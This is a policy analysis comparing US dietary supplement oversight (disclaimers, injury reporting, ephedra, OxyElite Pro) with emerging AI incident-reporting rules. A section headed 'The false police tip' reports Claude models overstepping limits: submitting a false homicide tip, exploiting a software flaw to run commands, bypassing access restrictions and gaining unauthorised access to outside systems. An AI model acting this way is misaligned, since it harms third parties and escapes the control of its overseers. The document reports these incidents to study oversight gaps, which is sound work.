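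Buyers report that disclaimers influence them more than the randomised experiments suggest. In *Nutritional supplement products*, a survey of physically active people, 59 percent said disclaimers and warnings influenced their purchases moderately or strongly. The experiments deserve more weight, because people probably overstate how carefully they read labels and a warning about side effects differs from the FDA notice.

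The claim that the disclaimer is supposed to qualify does change beliefs. Assadourian, Peterson and Navar (2025), in *Label Statements and Perceived Health Benefits of Dietary Supplements*, ran two online surveys in which each person saw one randomly chosen label:

- In the first, 2,239 adults saw a label for fish oil. Large trials have found that fish oil supplements don't prevent heart attacks, but 54 percent of people who saw a label without a health claim thought the product would probably lower the risk. With "supports heart health" on the label, 62.5 percent thought so.
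- In the second, 2,164 adults saw a label for "Viadin H", a supplement that the researchers had made up. About 40 percent of those who saw wording about the heart thought it would probably help prevent heart attacks, compared with about 20 percent of those who saw wording about the brain.

The wording made no clear difference to people who already took fish oil, who mostly believed in it anyway. Claims seem to matter most for new products, which buyers know nothing else about. A third fish oil label had an FDA-permitted claim about heart disease on the front and a small-print note on the back that the research was "not conclusive". People who saw it were about as optimistic as those who saw "supports heart health".

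These results support the suspicion that customers would read Cholestin's permitted claim about healthy cholesterol as a promise of treatment. But some people thought Viadin H would prevent cancer, which no label had suggested, so some answers were probably careless. Assadourian and colleagues also didn't test the standard disclaimer, and they measured beliefs instead of purchases. There is little evidence on whether the disclaimer changes what people buy.

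Some doctors worry about the FDA's plan to let companies print the disclaimer once instead of beside every claim. In Pharmacy Times' *FDA May Relax Dietary Supplement Warning Label Rules*, Pieter Cohen of Harvard Medical School warns that the change could weaken buyers' understanding. He may be right about a few careful readers, but the experiments suggest that most people weren't learning much from the disclaimer anyway.

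### Products that look alike

People may confuse supplements with medicines because the two look so similar. In a Polish survey, *Consumer Trust and Attitudes Towards Advertisements for Dietary Supplements*, 40 percent of respondents thought supplements were over-the-counter medicines. Only 5 percent knew they were food, as European law classifies them. More than half of the Polish health professionals in *Knowledge and Practices Regarding Dietary Supplements Among Healthcare Professionals in Poland* thought the two came in similar packaging.

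Sometimes the contents are the same too. *Health-Related Content of TV and Radio Advertising of Dietary Supplements* notes that companies in some countries register identical preparations as either supplements or medicines. Where a supplement is sold can add to the confusion. According to *Medication literacy and its social contextuality*, people judge a supplement's legitimacy partly by whether they find it in a pharmacy or a supermarket. All this is better evidence of people confusing supplements with their more regulated substitutes than the American surveys are, though Polish shoppers and packaging may differ from American ones.

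Chatbots are even harder to tell apart, because most have a box to type in and reply in fluent sentences, regardless of who made them or how much testing they have had. OpenAI launched ChatGPT as a website in November 2022 but didn't release an iPhone app until May 2023. In the meantime, other companies offered chatbots with similar names and icons in the app stores, and some charged for what OpenAI offered for free. The imitations show that sellers saw an advantage in looking like ChatGPT, but not how many customers were fooled, since some may have wanted any chatbot that worked on a phone.

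An app store may also make an app seem more credible, as a pharmacy does for a supplement. Apple reviews apps before listing them, but it looks mainly at things like security, privacy and payments. It doesn't check whether a companion app responds well to a suicidal user. Researchers could measure the confusion by showing people the store listings for a developer's own app and several imitations, and paying them a little for correctly identifying who made each one. They could also ask what people think Apple checked.

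### Trust borrowed from a tested model

An app built on another company's well-known model can gain trust by advertising that the model powers it. The claim is usually true, so consumer protection law offers little help, but users can easily take it to mean that the model's developer vouches for the whole app, including the parts the developer never tested.

The same problem can arise with derivative models, sometimes because of a label that the licence requires. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 requires companies that offer products built on the model to display "Built with Llama", even if their further training has weakened the safeguards that Meta tested. The label credits Meta and shows users which model the product was built on, but not what has changed since.

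Other apps don't name their model. Microsoft's Bing chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 for about five weeks in early 2023 before Microsoft said so. Asking the chatbot isn't reliable, because models can misidentify themselves. DeepSeek's V3, for example, sometimes identified itself as ChatGPT when it came out in December 2024. A company can also switch to a cheaper model without changing anything users see. Supplement buyers can at least read the ingredients on the bottle, though the list isn't always accurate.

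Researchers could measure how much trust an app gains from a famous model's name by giving everyone the same chatbot and changing only the label. One group would see no label, another would see "powered by" and the model's name, and a third would also read that the model's developer hadn't tested the app. The chatbot would give a few wrong answers on harmless subjects, and the researchers would count how many people acted on them without checking. If 40 percent of one group did so and 30 percent of another, a study with about 350 people in each group would have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

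Another group in the experiment could see a warning when the chatbot gives risky advice, instead of the same line at the bottom of every screen. Supplement labels can't time their warnings this way. Users would have a reason to read the warning at that moment, so it could work better than the notice on a bottle. It could also become just as easy to ignore after a week, so the experiment would have to last long enough for people to get used to it.

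### The belief that somebody must have approved it

Surveys of supplement buyers can't show whether AI users think the government has tested their chatbot. Supplement buyers may be generalising from drugs, but AI users have no approved class of AI products to generalise from. They might assume that somebody has checked AI, as they expect with medicines or cars. They might equally assume from the news that nobody regulates AI. In that case they would underestimate the testing that some frontier models undergo, and might see no reason to prefer those models to an altered copy from an anonymous source.

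A good survey would ask people about four particular products: a large developer's own chatbot, a companion app that runs on the same model, a company's fine-tuned assistant and an altered model from a hosting site. For each, it would ask whether the government had tested it, whether the maker had, and what the tests covered. It would include a "don't know" option and mix statements that are correct to agree with and statements that are wrong to agree with. If people gave much the same answers for all four products, they would be missing the difference that the rules create, even if they were right about one of them.

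Researchers should separately survey people who recommend AI tools. A teacher who suggests a homework app, or a doctor who mentions a wellness chatbot, has some of the influence over people's choices that doctors have with supplements. The residents' results suggest that the survey should ask both whether a product has been approved and what it means if it hasn't.

### Could a secret review become a selling point?

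In the research on supplements, FDA approval raised people's trust in a product, while a notice that the FDA hadn't evaluated it barely lowered their trust. This gives makers of open-weight models reason to worry about closed rivals that seem "government-approved". If the federal review affects trust in the same way, developers that take part will gain an advantage that exempt developers can't easily cancel by explaining why they weren't reviewed.

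A doctor or journalist can look up what FDA approval means, but not what the federal AI review means, because the review's framework is unpublished and its test is classified. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for stronger AI rules, criticized this secrecy in a post that Nolan quotes: "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work." Nolan also reports that officials from various parts of the administration will carry out the reviews instead of a single agency, so buyers won't have one body whose record they can judge.

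The government's review of a model covers only hacking, and no model can fail it, but a customer who hears that a model was reviewed could easily think it passed a general safety check. Officials also select models for review because they are unusually capable of causing harm, so being reviewed is partly a sign that a model is dangerous.

Shoppers may rely on a seal without knowing what it means. Consumer Reports asked people who had taken supplements what they look for when shopping, and the options included a "Test Labs USA" seal that it had invented. Fourteen percent said they look for that seal, the same share as for a real one from US Pharmacopeia, which sets quality standards for medicines. Some of the people who chose the invented seal probably answered carelessly, but others may trust anything that looks official.

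The review may not mislead AI customers, since developers may not advertise it and large companies that buy AI have security staff who can ask what it covered. An experiment could test this by offering people a choice between two equally good chatbots. Some would read that the government had reviewed one of them before release. Others would also read that the review covered only hacking and wasn't an approval. If the supplement findings carry over, reading about the review will lead more people to choose that chatbot, and the explanation will dissuade few of them.

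## What does injury reporting catch, and what does it miss?

A buyer who wrongly believes that somebody tested a supplement is relying on the FDA to hear about injuries afterwards. The Dietary Supplement and Nonprescription Drug Consumer Protection Act of 2006, which followed deaths linked to the weight-loss herb ephedra, requires firms to report serious complaints that they could previously have kept to themselves. But it did little to get injured people to complain.

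### From a racing heart to an FDA file

Suppose a 28-year-old man takes a weight-loss capsule for two weeks and then spends a night in hospital with a racing heart. Several things have to happen before the FDA can act on a report from the firm:

1. The man or his doctor suspects the capsule.
2. One of them contacts the firm on the label, which must give a US address or phone number for this purpose.
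3. The firm decides whether the event is serious. A hospital admission is, so the firm has 15 business days from receiving the complaint to send the FDA a report and a copy of the label. If the man had only had a headache, the firm would just have to keep a record.
4. FDA staff enter the report in a database, and medical officers judge how likely it is that the capsule caused the problem. Compliance staff may then inspect the firm, warn it or start legal action.

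Nobody is legally required to do either of the first two things. The firm's deadline also starts only when it receives the complaint, so a firm that hears about an injury six months after it happened can still report it on time.

According to GAO, a mandatory report needs only five things: a patient, a person who told the firm, the firm's own details, a suspect supplement, and a serious event or death. The FDA also asks about the patient's age, illnesses and other medicines, but firms can leave these out. If the firm learns more about the patient's condition within a year, it must send that too. Under the Act, filing a report isn't an admission that the product caused the harm, which removes one reason not to file.

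The man could also report directly to the FDA, online or through one of its complaint coordinators. Or he could call a poison centre for free advice from a nurse, pharmacist or doctor, but poison centres generally don't send individual supplement cases to the FDA.

A Japanese survey suggests that most reports are lost in the first two steps. *Behaviors of consumers, physicians and pharmacists in response to adverse events* (Chiba, Sato and colleagues, 2017) surveyed 3,095 people who said a supplement had made them ill. Over a third did nothing, 5.4 percent complained to the manufacturer and 5.8 percent told a public body. Most of those who didn't report thought the problem was too mild to report, which is often reasonable, since the most common symptom was diarrhoea.

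In a survey of 515 Japanese physicians, 131 had been consulted by patients about a bad reaction, and about 12 percent of those 131 reported it to a public body. When all 515 were asked why they didn't report such cases, 55 percent said it was hard to establish the cause and 43.5 percent said it wasn't clear where to report. Japanese manufacturers had no duty to report, so the American system should do better once a firm knows about an injury, but a firm can't report an injury it hasn't heard about.

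### The first four years of reports

The Act gave the FDA information it would not otherwise have had. GAO counted 6,307 supplement reports at the FDA from 2008 to 2011, and 71 percent were serious events that firms had to report. The yearly total more than doubled, from 1,119 to 2,480. Nearly all the growth came from mandatory reports, which rose from 689 to 2,040, while voluntary ones stayed at around 460 a year. FDA officials attributed the increase to tougher enforcement and a wave of lawsuits, which had shown firms the risk of not reporting. Some of the lawsuits were against the makers of Hydroxycut, a weight-loss product linked to liver damage.

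Poison centres still received more reports than the FDA. From 2008 to 2010 they handled 4,863 cases of bad reactions to supplements used as directed, compared with 3,827 reports at the FDA. GAO couldn't tell how many cases appeared in both sets, so the FDA missed somewhere between about 1,000 of the centres' cases (if every FDA report also reached a poison centre) and all 4,863 (if none did).

The FDA wanted to examine the centres' data but objected to the price. Four years of records would have cost $800,000 after a discount, twice what the agency had budgeted for processing and monitoring supplement reports in 2011. FDA officials thought they shouldn't have to pay, because federal money already supported the centres. By October 2012, negotiations by the FDA's food centre had stalled.

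In March 2008, health officials and poison centres in Florida, Georgia and Tennessee began hearing about hair loss, muscle cramps and joint pain in people who took two products, Total Body Formula and Total Body Mega Formula. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, used the national poison data to find other states with similar cases. Reporting works well for an outbreak like this, with unusual symptoms, few products and many cases close together.

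Most reports led to no visible FDA action. GAO compared mandatory reports with roughly 4,700 FDA actions on supplements, such as inspections, warning letters and import refusals. The FDA had already received a mandatory report about the same firm or product in only 61 cases, about 1 percent, and 47 of those actions were inspections. GAO couldn't confirm that the reports had prompted those 61 actions. The comparison somewhat understates the role of injury reports, because it left out voluntary ones, and many of the 4,700 actions must have concerned labels or factory conditions that no injury report would reveal.

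The main obstacle was establishing whether the product had caused the injury. FDA reviewers rated the link "certain" in 212 reports, or 3 percent, and couldn't judge it in 67 percent because too much information was missing. About a third of reports omitted age, and 98 percent of those about women and girls omitted pregnancy status. The ratings weren't very reliable either. When the FDA rechecked them for consistency during GAO's audit, the share rated "certain" fell from 14 percent to 3 percent.

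Weak evidence is a particular problem for supplements because the government must prove that an older ingredient is dangerous before removing it. A single incomplete report is almost no help in proving this. Officials can use several similar reports to decide what to investigate, but these accumulate slowly if the injury is rare. In the Hydroxycut case, a little over 20 reports arrived in seven years.

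Hardy, Stumpf and colleagues had the same difficulty with causation when they read 2,288 reports from the first two years for *Analysis of FDA mandated dietary supplement adverse event reports (AER) 2008-2009* (2012). They still found a cluster of serious events involving one exercise product, but concluded that the reports didn't suggest a widespread safety problem. One of the four researchers worked for a herbal trade association, but the conclusion would be weak even without that tie, because nobody knew what share of injuries the reports represented.

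FDA inspectors found 17 instances in which a firm failed to submit a mandatory injury report and three in which it submitted one late. An FDA official told GAO that companies that secretly add prescription drugs to their supplements probably don't report injuries either. Those companies sell some of the most dangerous products, so reporting is likely to be least complete for the products the FDA most needs to know about.

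### What the FDA has now

In 2013 firms had to mail mandatory reports on paper, and GAO complained that the FDA told the public too little about them. Both problems have eased. Reports now also arrive through an online portal. FDA's *Human Foods Complaint System (HFCS)* describes a database that anyone can download, with the product, symptoms and outcome in each case. Its current files cover January 2004 to September 30, 2025.

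More data hasn't made the rate of injury any clearer. FDA's *README File for the Data Extract from the Human Foods Complaint System* (2026) warns that nobody can use the reports to estimate how often supplements cause harm. The database covers ordinary foods as well as supplements, and its reports range from odd tastes to deaths. Some injuries appear twice because a patient and a doctor both reported them. If the number of reports about a product doubles, more people may be getting hurt, but sales may also have grown, or the firm may have started recording complaints more carefully.

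In November 2025, the health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) began another review of the FDA's oversight, *Audit of the Food and Drug Administration's Oversight of Dietary Supplements* (2025). The auditors will first count how many facilities are registered, how many are due for inspection and how many have been inspected. They will then check whether the FDA followed federal requirements at selected facilities. They expect to finish in the 2027 fiscal year, which ends in September 2027. The results could show whether inspectors visit often enough to catch firms that hide complaints, but not how many injured people never complained.

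### Checking the reports against hospital records

Estimating how many injuries go unreported requires a count that doesn't depend on anyone choosing to report them. *Emergency Department Visits for Adverse Events Related to Dietary Supplements* (Geller, Shehab and colleagues, 2015) provides the best available count, using 63 hospitals chosen to represent all American hospitals with emergency departments. Trained staff read the records of every emergency visit and identified 3,667 cases from 2004 to 2013 in which the treating clinician had explicitly blamed a supplement. The researchers then weighted each case by the number of similar cases it represented nationally, about 63 on average.

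Dietary supplements sent people to emergency rooms an estimated 23,005 times a year, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 18,611 to 27,398. About 2,154 of these visits led to a hospital stay. The FDA received an average of 1,577 reports a year from 2008 to 2011, equal to 6.9 percent of the estimated number of annual visits.

The FDA's total and the hospital estimate count different things, so their ratio of about 7 percent isn't the share of injuries reported to the FDA. The hospital estimate includes many events that a firm wouldn't have to report, since nine in ten patients went home from the emergency department. A fifth of the visits involved young children who took supplements unsupervised. The FDA's total includes deaths, which the hospital study excluded, and people who never went to an emergency department. Nobody matched individual patients across the two sources, so the reports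 can't be treated as a subset of the visits.

Comparing only hospital stays is fairer, because firms must report any they hear of. GAO found 1,836 reports that mentioned a hospital stay, an average of 459 a year.

| Comparison | FDA reports a year | Hospital estimate a year | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reports, 2008–2011, and all emergency visits | 1,577 | 23,005 | 6.9% |
| Reports in 2011 alone, and all emergency visits | 2,480 | 23,005 | 10.8% |
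| Reports of a hospital stay, and emergency visits that led to one | 459 | 2,154 | 21% |

Even the last ratio is uncertain. Given the study's margin of error for hospital stays, it could be anywhere from about 15 to 34 percent, and some of the patients in the FDA's reports may have entered hospital without passing through an emergency department. The hospital estimate may be too low, because patients often don't mention supplements and doctors may not suspect them, but doctors can also wrongly blame a supplement. The FDA probably receives reports of a minority of serious injuries, and the 6.9 percent figure is too precise to repeat without its caveats.

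After allowing for population growth, Geller and colleagues found no significant change in the rate of emergency visits between 2004–2005 and 2012–2013. Mandatory reports nearly tripled in the middle of that period, so the increase was probably in reporting rather than in injuries.

The hospital data and the FDA's mandatory reports also differ in which products appear most often. With unsupervised children excluded, weight-loss products accounted for a quarter of hospital visits, more than any other category. Weight-loss and energy products together caused 72 percent of the visits for chest pain, palpitations or a racing heart, mostly among people aged 20 to 34. But six of the ten products with the most mandatory reports were multivitamins, and only two were for weight loss. The comparison is imperfect because one ranking covers categories and the other individual products, and because so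 many people take multivitamins. Still, a large vitamin company with a customer helpline will probably report more than a small firm selling diet pills online, even if its product is safer.

Emergency records capture allergic reactions, choking and sudden heart symptoms well, but they poorly capture liver damage that develops over months, or a supplement that stops a prescription drug from working. The researchers also couldn't calculate how risky each product was, because there was so little data on how many people took it.

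### What counts as an AI incident?

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents". Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the final New York law aligns some key definitions with California's. In both states, an incident counts if it is one of these:

- harm from a catastrophic risk coming true (mass casualties or billion-dollar damage)
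- death or injury after somebody steals or tampers with a frontier model's weights
- death or injury after the developer loses control of the model
- a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely

The EU AI Act defines "serious incident" more broadly, to include one person's death or serious harm to one person's health. The definition also includes serious damage to property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights.

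| Law | Who must report | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 supplement Act | The firm named on the label | FDA | 15 business days after receiving the complaint |
| SB 53 | All frontier developers | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| RAISE, from January 2027 | All frontier developers | New York's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
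| EU AI Act's rules for models | Providers of models with systemic risk | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" |

Members of the public can also report incidents in California, according to the California Legislature's summary of the bill, though most couldn't know that a developer had lost control of a model. New York's deadline was among the most contentious points in the negotiations, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips. New York may also let developers satisfy its reporting rule by complying with a federal one, according to Davis Polk, another law firm. In Europe, a voluntary code of practice makes the vague deadline specific, with first reports due between two and 15 days after the provider learns of its model's involvement, depending on the harm.

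A California report need only include the date, the reason the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model, according to the text of the law on Counsel Stack. That may be enough for an emergency office that needs to act quickly. But supplement reports show that causation is hard to judge later if the facts needed to judge it are optional. For an AI incident, those facts would include the exact model version, the app's instructions and the conversation.

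Suppose a woman uses a companion app that runs on a frontier developer's model. Over several weeks the chatbot encourages her to stop taking her prescribed tablets, and she ends up in hospital. If a supplement had put her there, the firm named on the label would have to report a complaint about it, even without proof that the supplement caused the harm. Under SB 53 and RAISE, neither the model's developer nor the app firm would have to report anything, because only one person was hurt, nobody stole the model's weights, and bad advice from a chatbot is hard to describe as a loss of control.

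In Europe her injury could count as a serious incident. If the model poses systemic risk and contributed to the harm, its provider must report what it knows, but it may never hear of the injury. The app firm has no similar duty unless its product falls into a high-risk category.

Other American rules require only limited reporting. If the app were legally a medical device, its maker would generally have 30 days to tell the FDA about a death or serious injury, which gives the maker another reason to call it a wellness product. From July 2027, California's companion-chatbot law will require operators to report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. This figure will leave out any crisis the app didn't recognise, so an app that missed every suicidal user would report zero.

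### What can each company see?

The supplement Act makes the firm named on the label responsible for reporting injuries, so a patient doesn't have to work out which supplier made the bad ingredient. An AI product may have no equivalent firm, and the evidence about a harm is often split between companies.

| | Original model developer | Wrapper company | Maker of an altered copy |
|---|---|---|---|
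| The conversation | Yes in its own app; for a wrapper, only the traffic it keeps | Yes, if it keeps records | Only if the copy runs on its servers |
| Who the user is | Usually in its own app, rarely behind a wrapper | Usually has an account or email address | Not for people who download the copy |
| What happened to the user afterwards | Only if somebody tells it | Only if somebody tells it, but complaints are likeliest to arrive here | Almost never |
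| The same failure in other apps | Yes, across its own customers | No | No |

In the woman's case, the app firm might get an angry email from her sister and could look up the conversations, but it wouldn't know whether the model had given similar advice in other apps. The model's developer could search for similar advice across many customers, which no supplier of supplement ingredients could do. But it might have deleted the traffic, and it wouldn't know that anyone had gone to hospital. If the firm forwarded the sister's email to the developer, they could combine what they know, but no frontier rule requires the firm to forward it.

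Altered copies of open-weight models are much harder to track. When someone runs one on a laptop, the original developer sees nothing, and the person who altered the model may see little more than a download count and some comments. The only evidence may be on the user's own machine, and the user may have good reason not to show it to anyone. A company that runs an altered copy on its own servers, however, can keep records as any other app company can.

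### The false police tip

Companies that frontier rules do cover can also be slow to find and report problems, even ones in their own records. On July 18, 2026, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page was on a Philadelphia police site that collects tips about unsolved murders. The model filled in the form, indicating that it might have information about a case. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic told them. They then found it in their records, but the site had marked it as spam and never forwarded it to officers.

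Anthropic told the police on October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. That was 81 days after the event. Two days later the company published a wider account, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which covers cases where Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, or got round restrictions on data and web access. Anthropic judged the cases to have had "minimal real-world impact". It notified each government agency involved and briefed the White House. The published account leaves out most organisations' names and some details, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

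The delay doesn't seem to have broken any reporting law. The tip injured nobody and probably wasn't a critical safety incident, so no frontier deadline applied. Even if one had, it would have started only when Anthropic discovered or confirmed the incident. The police couldn't have complained sooner because they didn't know anything had happened, just as a patient might never connect a racing heart with a supplement.

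Detection took even longer in an earlier case, from January 2026, which Anthropic missed until August. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes it as one of four occasions on which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The company found the other three by searching about 141,000 transcripts. It found this one when staff were gathering transcripts to share with METR, an outside group that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no other case as severe.

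A supplement maker can't search the past like this because it has no record of what each capsule did to each customer. An AI company that keeps its logs can look for a problem that nobody noticed at the time, but Anthropic needed about seven months to find a serious event in records it already held, and found it while preparing to show them to outsiders. A small app firm is unlikely to search as thoroughly. Anthropic also chose to publish both accounts, as OpenAI did when it disclosed six reports of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour by its models in September. Developers that publish nothing may have fewer incidents, or may not have looked for them.

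### Can voluntary databases fill the gaps?

Several public databases record AI harms without relying on these laws. The AI Incident Database takes submissions from anyone, and its editors work mostly from news reports. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mainly rich countries, runs a monitor that uses software to find incidents in the news.

These databases cover more kinds of product than the frontier rules do. A companion app or an altered model can appear in them after harming just one person, even if its maker used almost no computing power. Anyone can read the entries, whereas SB 53 exempts developers' incident reports from California's public records law. California's emergency office must publish a yearly summary of those reports from 2027, but without identifying details. A researcher studying how chatbots have harmed teenagers will learn more from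 the public databases than from the reports the frontier rules require.

However, the databases mostly record what journalists notice. A lawsuit over an American teenager's death produces dozens of articles, while a similar death involving an obscure app in a small country may produce none. The number of entries can rise because AI causes more harm, because more people use it or because more reporters cover it. An entry can describe anything from a single bad answer to a fraud with thousands of victims. Editors can't demand a company's logs, so they often can't establish whether the AI caused the harm. No database could have listed the false police tip before October, because nobody outside Anthropic knew about it.

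Voluntary reports of supplement injuries stayed flat while mandatory ones nearly tripled, which gives little reason to expect voluntary reporting to become complete. Poison centres are the exception. They probably receive so many reports because callers get immediate advice, whereas someone who reports a chatbot to a database gets little in return.

AI also has no equivalent of the hospital estimate, so nobody knows even roughly what share of serious harm the reports capture. Researchers could use the same method to count emergency visits in which a clinician blamed a chatbot. If there were 10,000 such visits a year nationally, a sample like Geller's would contain about 160, enough for a rough estimate. But clinicians would first have to start asking patients about chatbots, and many still don't ask about supplements.

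## What went wrong on the less regulated side, and how long did it take to act?

Injury reports protect people only if somebody acts on them. Ephedra, a weight-loss herb, stayed on sale for more than nine years after the FDA first told doctors about bad reactions to it. OxyElite Pro, a later weight-loss supplement, was off the market two months after doctors warned about it.

A regulator may be slow to act because the law gave it too little power, because it didn't know enough, or because a seller was breaking the law and getting away with it. The difference matters because a new rule may not stop a seller who already ignores the old ones.

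### Ephedra

Ephedra, also called ma huang, is a plant containing stimulants known as ephedrine alkaloids, which raise blood pressure and heart rate much as adrenaline does. Companies sold it for weight loss and athletic performance, and the industry estimated that Americans took up to 3 billion servings a year. The main events were:

- **September 1994:** An FDA bulletin told doctors about bad reactions to ephedra. DSHEA became law the next month.
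- **February 1995:** The FDA warned the public about a product that combined ephedra with caffeine.
- **June 1997:** The agency proposed to cap the dose below 8 milligrams a serving, limit use to seven days, require warnings and ban combinations with other stimulants.
- **April 2000:** It withdrew the limits on dose and duration, days after concluding that ephedra supplements were a "significant public health hazard".
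- **September 2001:** It stopped companies selling certain over-the-counter drugs that combined ephedrine with a stimulant or painkiller.
- **February 2004:** It banned ephedra supplements, with effect from April 12.

The FDA withdrew its proposed serving limit for ephedra in 2000, partly because of criticism from GAO. *Dietary Supplements Containing Ephedra* (Crosse, 2003), testimony by a GAO official, explains that the agency had based the limit on only 13 injury reports. GAO had a point, since 13 reports can suggest that a product is dangerous but can hardly show that the danger starts at 8 milligrams. GAO never said ephedra was safe, and it urged the FDA to investigate further. Still, the withdrawal left consumers without any federal dose limit for four more years.

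The 2001 rule is the clearest example of the legal divide's odd effects. For two and a half years, companies couldn't sell certain drugs that combined ephedrine with a stimulant, but they could sell supplements that combined plant-derived ephedrine with caffeine. One of the country's largest supplement sellers sold such a product, Metabolife 356.

### The complaints Metabolife withheld

In April 1998, while the FDA was considering its 1997 proposal, Metabolife and its founder, Michael Ellis, told the agency that no customer had ever notified them of a serious health event caused by the product. In February 1999 they claimed a "claims-free history". According to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of California (2008), the company's own documents contained reports of seizures, heart attacks and strokes.

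Metabolife handed over its records in 2002. GAO found 14,684 call records from May 1997 to July 2002 that described at least one bad reaction. They included 18 reports of heart attacks, 26 of strokes, 43 of seizures and 5 of deaths, although some customers may have called more than once. In 97 percent of the serious cases with a recorded dose, the customer had taken no more than the label recommended, so misuse doesn't seem to explain most of them. However, fewer than half of the serious records included the dose.

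The records were poor evidence of cause. Some consisted of a single word, and the company hadn't systematically followed up the calls. GAO had just criticised the FDA for relying on weak reports, so thousands more might not have saved the 1997 proposal. But the agency would have learned from them that its own total, 2,277 ephedra reports in about ten years, was far too low.

Metabolife had no duty to report these complaints before the 2006 law, but lying to the FDA about them was already a crime. When Ellis pleaded guilty in November 2007, his lawyer told the court that Ellis had known the 1999 statement was false (U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of California, 2007). A judge sentenced him to six months in custody and a $20,000 fine.

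### Defending the ban in court

The FDA banned ephedra under existing law. Its *Final Rule Declaring Dietary Supplements Containing Ephedrine Alkaloids Adulterated* (2004) relied on DSHEA's ban on supplements that pose an "unreasonable risk", which the agency interpreted to mean that a product's risks outweigh its benefits. The best evidence of a benefit was for modest, short-term weight loss, too little to improve heart health. The agency weighed this against the risk of heart attack, stroke and death. By then it had linked as many as 155 deaths to ephedra, according to California Healthline's *FDA Issues Final Rule To Ban Sales of Ephedra by April 12*, though these links don't prove that ephedra caused each death.

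Nutraceutical Corporation challenged the ban, arguing that a daily dose of 10 milligrams or less was safe enough to sell. The FDA had little direct evidence about doses that low. DSHEA hadn't required companies to run trials, and after so many reports of serious injury, the agency thought it would be unethical to sponsor any. It commissioned a pharmacologist, Mario Inchiosa, who used studies of adrenaline to estimate the effects of small amounts of ephedrine. He concluded that even 9 milligrams a day might be dangerous.

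In 2005 a federal judge in Utah ruled for the company. She thought that weighing benefits against risks in effect made sellers prove their products worked, which DSHEA doesn't require. She also dismissed Inchiosa's analysis as a "hypothetical mathematical model" and held that the FDA couldn't meet its burden of proof by saying nobody had identified a safe dose.

The 10th Circuit reversed the decision in August 2006. It found that a risk can be "unreasonable" only in comparison with something, so the FDA had to consider benefits (Justice Department, *Nutraceutical Corp. v. von Eschenbach*). The FDA still had the burden of proof and had gathered the evidence itself, and the court held that it had met that burden at every dose. The case then returned to Utah, where Cassell gave judgment for the FDA (*Nutraceutical Corp. v. Von Eschenbach*, 2007). The Supreme Court declined to hear the company's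 appeal (U.S. Supreme Court, *Nutraceutical Corp. v. Von Eschenbach*, 2007).

All three causes of delay were present. The law gave the FDA enough power to ban ephedra but made it prove a risk that no seller had been required to study. Metabolife withheld information from the agency and broke the law by lying about it. The burden of proof probably caused the most delay, because the FDA took well over a year to issue a ban even after it had Metabolife's records.

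### OxyElite Pro

USPlabs, a Texas company, was already in trouble over OxyElite Pro before anyone connected it with liver injuries. An earlier version contained DMAA, a stimulant. The FDA had received more than 100 reports of illness, including six deaths, among users of that version and a similar product, Jack3d, according to *FDA Uses New Authorities To Get OxyElite Pro Off the Market* (2013), an agency post republished by the Taylor Hooton Foundation. RAPS, an association for regulatory professionals, reported that in April 2013 the agency sent the company a warning letter about DMAA.

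Other versions of OxyElite Pro contained aegeline, a synthetic copy of a compound found in an Asian tree. That ingredient led to a second dispute, which moved much faster:

- **April 10, 2013:** The first patient in the outbreak fell ill, by investigators' later estimate.
- **September 9:** Hawaii's health department learned of seven previously healthy people with severe hepatitis and liver failure. All seven had reportedly taken OxyElite Pro.
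- **October 11:** The FDA warned USPlabs that its aegeline products were adulterated, because the company had never filed the required notice for a new ingredient.
- **November 6:** The FDA told the company that it could order a recall if the company didn't start one itself.
- **November 9:** USPlabs recalled the products.

FDA's *Annual Report to Congress on the Use of Mandatory Recall Authority* (2015) gives a final count of 97 patients, 72 of whom had reported using an OxyElite Pro product. At least 47 went to hospital, at least three received liver transplants and one died.

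Five months passed between the first illness and the call to Hawaii's health department, because nobody had yet seen a pattern. The recall came two months after the call. National reporting systems weren't much help in spotting the pattern. When investigators looked for similar cases around the country, they found 40 patients, but the poison-centre data and the FDA's reporting system each contained only seven of them.

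Once the FDA knew, it had an easier case than with ephedra. Selling a new ingredient without the required notice was illegal whether or not the ingredient hurt anyone. The agency also had the recall power Congress granted in 2011, which it had started to use once before. But a proper notice might not have prevented the injuries. The FDA would have had 75 days to examine whatever safety evidence USPlabs had, which might not have shown a rare effect on the liver.

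Some doctors dispute that there was a single outbreak. Teschke and Eickhoff (2016), in *The Honolulu Liver Disease Cluster at the Medical Center*, reexamined the cases from the Honolulu hospital where doctors first noticed the pattern. They argue that the patients had several different diseases, including viral hepatitis and liver failure from acetaminophen, a common painkiller, and that many had taken more than one supplement or drug.

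Some of the early evidence looks stronger than it was. In CDC's *Notes from the Field*, 24 of 29 Hawaii patients had used OxyElite Pro, but investigators had counted only people who took a weight-loss or muscle-building supplement. If OxyElite Pro was popular, a high share was likely even if the product was harmless. It is more persuasive that 12 of the 29 had taken no supplement except OxyElite Pro, and that seven of the ten available liver biopsies were consistent with injury from a drug or toxin. Teschke and Eickhoff's objections are a good reason to doubt particular diagnoses but a weak argument against the recall, because the FDA needed only a "reasonable probability" of serious harm.

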